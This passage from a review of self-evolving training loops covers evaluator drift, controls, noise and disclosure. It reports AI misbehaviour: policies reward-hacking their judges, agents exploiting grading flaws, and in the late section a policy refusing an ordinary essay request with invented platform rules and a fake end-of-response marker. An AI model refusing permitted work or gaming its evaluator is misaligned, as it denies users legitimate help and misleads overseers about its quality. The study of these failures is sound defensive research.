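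The paper defines an ideal distribution of answers, which gives each possible answer the probability it should have under human safety standards. It first assumes that nearly all of this probability falls on a set of safe answers. It measures safety by how far the agents' distribution is from the ideal one. A system is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state and chance, with no new information about the ideal distribution. In each round, the agents produce a finite sample of answers, can filter it by their own standards, and train to make the sampled answers more likely.

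The argument has two parts. In the first, a standard result from information theory gives:

information about human standards after an update ≤ information before it

This shows that an isolated system can't learn anything new about what people want. The system need not forget what it already knows, though, because the two sides of the inequality can be equal. For example, a frozen judge trained on human preferences before the loop began could keep what it learned indefinitely.

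The second part concerns rare answers. If one kind of safe answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agents draw 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the samples is of that kind. The paper's second assumption is that when the samples include neither this kind of answer nor anything close to it, its probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. Over many rounds, parts of the safe set could disappear.

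This is a plausible way to lose rare but important behaviour, such as a warning about an unusual drug interaction. Rare unsafe answers can disappear in the same way, and a rare answer can also become more probable if the sample happens to contain several examples of it. The safety measure also gets worse if the agents keep giving only safe answers but concentrate on a few of them. The theorem applies only once some safe answers have become this rare. Its corollary concludes that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward" worse safety, which is a weaker result than the impossibility claimed in the abstract.

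The training rule is also simpler than in most loops covered here. It has no reward that pushes the policy away from bad answers, and every agent learns, so there can be no frozen judge.

The paper also reports on two self-evolving systems based on Qwen3-8B, each run for 20 rounds. In one, a model that writes questions and a model that answers them trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the first system, the average harmfulness of replies to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. The second resisted such prompts better but lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA.

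These results fit the theory, but each system was compared only with its own starting point. Without a matched run that received outside corrections, we can't tell how much of the decline came from isolation and how much from further training of any kind. The replies were also fairly harmful to begin with.

The other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The paper treats it as a closed system, but it is weak evidence about isolated systems because people appear to have influenced many of its agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used irregular posting as a sign of human prompting, since agents running on their own tend to post at regular intervals. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 54.8% appeared to be human-influenced and only 15.3% autonomous. None of the viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. These episodes included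 one of the paper's main examples, Crustafarianism, a religion that the agents supposedly invented and then accepted. Timing is indirect evidence, but a security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* suggests several remedies. Developers could use an outside verifier to filter the agents' answers before training, or regularly add real-world data, and either would end the isolation. They could also compare the agents with the original model every few rounds and restore an earlier version if the agents have moved too far. This could limit drift without new outside information, which again suggests that the trilemma is less strict than its name implies. But the comparison would use KL divergence, which can miss a harmful change that needs only a small departure from the original model.

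Restoring an earlier evaluator also does not fix a policy that has already trained on the bad evaluator's scores. Chen and colleagues find little research that tests systems again after they resume learning.

### Consistency and adversaries in place of labels

In the EvoLM paper, Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that every external source of reward limits how far a policy can improve, because people can't supervise abilities beyond their own and fixed criteria can't adapt as the policy changes. They conclude that a reward that co-evolves with the policy removes both limits.

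The point about fixed criteria has some support, but people can often check work they couldn't have produced. A programmer who can't find a faster algorithm can still test whether a proposed one is faster and gives the right output. EvoLM also keeps an external limit, since its small frozen judge has to apply every rubric. The evidence that its policy improved comes from benchmarks outside the loop.

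Li and colleagues describe EvoLM as drawing out evaluative knowledge that the model already has. Internal consistency can do this when a model is right more often than wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. At 40% accuracy, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Rewarding agreement strengthens whichever answer is already more common, and the model's votes alone can't establish whether it is usually right.

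Committing to an answer before judging had a similar limit in the self-play experiments, and URPO's judge still needed labelled rankings.

Adversarial training offers more, because it looks for answers on which the evaluator fails. Wang and colleagues note that one such method, APO, needs no new human labels at each step, so it can get more use out of existing ones. But finding a disputed answer doesn't show whether it is good. A test can often show that for code, but essays need a person or a rule, and a rule such as rejecting every paper in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's adversarial pool can be wrong.

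## How to test a loop whose evaluator changes

Even with a good anchor, developers have to work out how much of a rising score comes from a better policy and how much from a changed evaluator. The basic test is to save every version of both and have each evaluator score each policy on the same questions.

### Scoring every policy with every evaluator

Suppose a loop reports that its average score rose from 60 to 70. The 60 is the old evaluator's score for the old policy, and the 70 is the new evaluator's score for the new policy. Scoring the other two combinations completes the table (the numbers are invented):

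| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60 | 68 |
| New policy | 61 | 70 |

Down each column, the policy gained 1 point under the old evaluator and 2 under the new one. The new evaluator also scores the same policy 8 or 9 points higher than the old one does, as each row shows. The change in policy therefore accounts for only 1 or 2 points of the 10-point increase.

The gains measured by the old and new evaluators may differ just because the new one spreads its scores more widely. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores makes them easier to compare. The new evaluator may also have detected a real improvement that the old one missed, or it may share a blind spot with the policy.

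The table can't show which of these is true. If the policy has learned to add confident false details that both evaluators reward, both columns will show a gain. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of shared shortcut. An outside measure, such as hidden tests or human readers, is still needed to show whether the gain is real, especially when the columns move in opposite directions, for example if the old evaluator's score falls from 60 to 58 while the new one's rises from 68 to 71.

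Saving an evaluator means saving everything that affects its scores, including judge weights, rubrics, prompts, the reward program and any search results it used. Even a saved copy of DynamicRubric's generator would write different criteria for the old and new policies, because it reads a policy's answers first. The two scores in a column would then not be comparable. A developer could avoid this by showing the generator a mixture of both policies' answers and applying the resulting criteria to all of them.

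Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend the same two comparisons for safety tests. Rescoring a saved system with several versions of the evaluator shows evaluator drift, and scoring successive systems with one fixed evaluator shows how the system changed:

change in risk = new system's risk − old system's risk, both measured by the fixed evaluator

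A fixed evaluator can miss new kinds of failure, so the paper suggests adding tests over time while keeping the old ones. If a new test finds a fault at step 1,000, developers should also run that test on earlier checkpoints, because the fault may have been there all along. The paper does not try these methods out, and it leaves open how independent the evaluator has to be from the system it judges.

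### Measuring drift on saved answers

For a single criterion, Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of answers at the start of training and again later:

drift = 1 − correlation between current and initial scores

Suppose four saved answers first score 3, 5, 6 and 8. With rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, four possible later results look like this:

| Later scores | What happened | Correlation | Drift |
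|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 8, 10 | Every score rose by 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 6, 5, 8 | The middle two swapped places | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8, 6, 5, 3 | The order reversed | −1 | 2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | All the answers tied | Undefined | Undefined |

The formula doesn't detect a uniform rise in scores, like much of the growing leniency in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, so developers should also track the average score. It also gives no result when all the answers tie, which is one of the failures developers most need to detect.

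A judge that scores the same answer differently from one reading to the next will show some drift even if nothing has changed. Scoring the answers twice with the initial evaluator gives a baseline for this variation. Drift isn't necessarily bad, since an evaluator that corrects its early mistakes will drift too. Shan and Shao suggest using human labels or a fixed judge as a reference, and regenerating the rubric or calling in human auditors if the correlation falls too far. They acknowledge that the measure still needs empirical validation.

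### Comparing reward with truth on current answers

Saved answers can't show how well the evaluator judges the policy's current answers. If the questions have an answer key, the loop can record whether each new answer is correct without using the results in training, as the GSM8K self-play experiment did for its test questions.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a frozen 26-billion-parameter judge. The judge's reward is its estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct, which the researchers had adjusted using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. If the estimates are right, the average reward should equal the share of correct answers:

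gap = average reward − share of correct answers

Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the judge was slightly too harsh. For an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, the gap was between −0.09 and −0.13.

The average can hide errors that cancel out. If half the answers are correct, and the judge gives 0.7 to every correct answer and 0.3 to every wrong one, the gap is zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also measured calibration error. They grouped answers by the probability that the judge gave them, and averaged the difference between that probability and the share that were correct. This error was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. (It would be 0.3 in the example.)

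For GRPO, it also matters whether the judge correctly ranks answers to the same question. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, their judge ranked that answer first 59% of the time and the ordinary judge 52%. But in 57% of all groups the answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking could not help there.

The gap also depends on which questions the policy receives. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the same judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Without any update, the judge had gone from slightly underestimating correctness to overestimating it. The gap could move in the same way in a loop like RACE, which changes the policy's mix of training questions. Recording the gap separately for easy and hard questions would make this visible.

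These experiments used one run per reward and only mathematics problems, and the researchers' own company built the judge. They show how to monitor an evaluator, but the judge never changed, so they didn't test whether an evaluator that keeps learning would stay calibrated.

For essays, people would have to grade a random sample of current answers. If they grade 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and about half are acceptable, the standard error is about 0.035, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

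The results of such an audit should stay out of the reward, the agent's notes and the choice of checkpoint. In EvoRS's roleplay run, Li and colleagues kept an audit hidden from the agent and found that its rate of serious failures fell further after the agent repaired the reward system at step 45. This is better evidence that the repair worked than a higher reward would be, although in a single run the timing could be a coincidence.

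### Controls that isolate co-evolution

These measurements can show that the policy improved, but not that updating the evaluator caused the improvement. Gong and colleagues define the effect of updating a component as the difference between a run that updates it and a matched run that freezes it, after the same number of steps. Both runs need the same starting point and outside measure. The comparison isolates the update if both runs also receive the same questions, but includes the update's effect on later training data if each run chooses its own.

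A loop with a changing evaluator needs several comparison runs, because freezing the evaluator at the start leaves other explanations open:

| Comparison run | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Evaluator frozen at the start | Does updating the evaluator help at all? |
| Evaluator trained for half the run, then frozen | Does a good evaluator go stale, or was the original one poor? |
| Final evaluator used throughout, as in an EvoRS ablation | Does the benefit come from the final evaluator or from the changes along the way? |
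| Evaluator trained first, then the policy, as in EvoLM's sequential runs | Do the two need to learn together? |
| Evaluator given the same extra training on old answers, as in a DynamicRubric test | Do the current policy's answers matter, or only the extra training? |
| Random rewards | How much does the policy improve without a useful evaluator? |
| Answer key as the reward | How much could it improve with a nearly perfect one? |

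Agnihotri and Kapoor's results show why the last two rows are useful. Their policy answered 72.2% of test problems correctly before training and 72.8% after training on random rewards. It reached 75.5% after training with the ordinary judge, 76.8% with the calibrated judge and 76.9% with the answer key. So most of the gain came from the calibrated judge and not from training alone, and a better judge could hardly have raised accuracy further in this setup. The calibrated judge's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary one is much less certain, because testing one checkpoint twice gave 73.9% and 74.9%.

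The runs should also use the same amount of computation. If updating the evaluator takes a third of a loop's computation, a run with a fixed evaluator could use that third for 50% more policy steps or a larger judge.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the result. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the best checkpoints of a co-evolving run and a run without co-evolution both solved 71.0% of held-out problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, within five attempts. Comparing only those checkpoints would have shown a tie, but by iteration 6 the co-evolving run had fallen back to its starting level, and its gains never carried over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The paper also warns that a rising pass rate during training may mean only that the model is getting better at the training loop.

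### How noise can look like progress

Even with the right controls, random variation can produce an apparent improvement. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied this in agents with frozen model weights that improve by revising their prompts, skills, memories or surrounding code. They ran seven methods a total of 1,030 times and separated two sources of variation:

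variance of a score = variance between tests of the same agent + variance between runs of the same method

Testing one finished agent many times reduces only the first. To compare two methods, researchers also have to repeat the whole run. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly:

runs per method = 15.7 × (standard deviation of a single result / difference)²

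Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, single results typically had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point lead would take 23 runs per method. EvoLM led the better of its sequential runs by 1 point. If its results had a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting that lead would take 16 runs per method.

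Noise also affects the loop itself, because the loop uses noisy scores to decide which changes to keep. Zeng and colleagues measured the true quality of 100 candidate skills, which are written instructions for the agent, using many attempts per task, and found that some were clearly better than others. But a selector given only one attempt per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

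In 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench, the loops' own validation scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same agents with eight attempts per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. So nearly all the apparent progress came from repeatedly keeping candidates that had scored well by luck.

Gains large enough to rise above the noise may still reflect flawed grading. The researchers looked for a single instruction that might explain each of the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks. Adding just that instruction to the original agent reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction often exploited a flaw in the grading, such as accepting only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

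The results on selection come only from Terminal-Bench, and Zeng and colleagues caution that training a model's weights may behave differently. GRPO combines many scored answers in each update, which may average out some of the noise. The Red Queen Gödel Machine revises code around a frozen model, so the results apply to it fairly directly. EvoRS trains its policy's weights, but it chooses among a few candidate reward systems using 48 recorded answers, so it could also select one that scored well by chance.

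Gong and colleagues suggest a check on this kind of selection, which requires keeping the rejected candidates:

selection shift = average risk of accepted candidates − average risk of all candidates

In their example, one proposed update leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, so the average is 20%. A rule that always accepts the second update has a shift of 10 percentage points towards harm. The same calculation would work for evaluators, with risk measured by errors on outside labels. A shift near zero would mean that the acceptance rule is no better than random choice.

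### A strong judge that rewarded refusals

Checking the policy with a much stronger judge is not always enough to avoid most of these problems, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then froze these judges and used them to train policies. The gold-standard judge scored those policies on 1,000 test prompts.

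Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored the answer immediately. The first column of figures gives their agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores for the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
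| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict how training would turn out. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point, but training with only one of them produced policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it still learned to exploit it.

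The researchers discovered the problem with the seemingly excellent successful policies only by reading their answers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B produced a refusal that cited supposed platform rules against writing text. The refusal was followed by a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented rule against writing such essays. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

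The gold-standard judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Two policies built on Qwen models did not do as well on that benchmark, so the trick doesn't always carry over.

The reasoning judges probably caused this because they were such close copies of the gold-standard judge. A policy that exploits a close copy will often find weaknesses in the original too. The other small judges had different weaknesses, which the gold-standard judge could detect.

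In this experiment, neither cross-scoring nor a second language model would have revealed the problem, because the training judge, the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1 all rated the final policy highly. Reading a modest number of answers did reveal it. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including it. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 63%.

The length of the test matters too. Gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies needed that long to find an effective strategy. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no reward hacking in their main experiment, which lasted only 100 steps.

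A stable benchmark score for the evaluator isn't enough either, because its preferences can shift on other kinds of question, as Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026). Even an accurate evaluator can provide a poor training signal, like the scalar reward model that Chen and colleagues compared with RACE.

### What to disclose

A paper about a loop with a changing evaluator should disclose:

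- which components the loop updates, how often, and what it carries over from one round to the next
- the scores that early and late evaluators give to early and late policies on the same questions
- the outside measure, and whether it influenced the reward, the choice of evaluator or the choice of checkpoint
- whether the policy, the training judge and any outside judge come from the same family of models
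- the number of complete runs, with the variation between runs and between repeated tests of one model
- results at the final step as well as at the best checkpoint
- the computing cost of each run, including comparison runs with a fixed evaluator
- the evaluator changes that the loop rejected, as well as those it kept
- a random sample of the final policy's answers, with the number that people read
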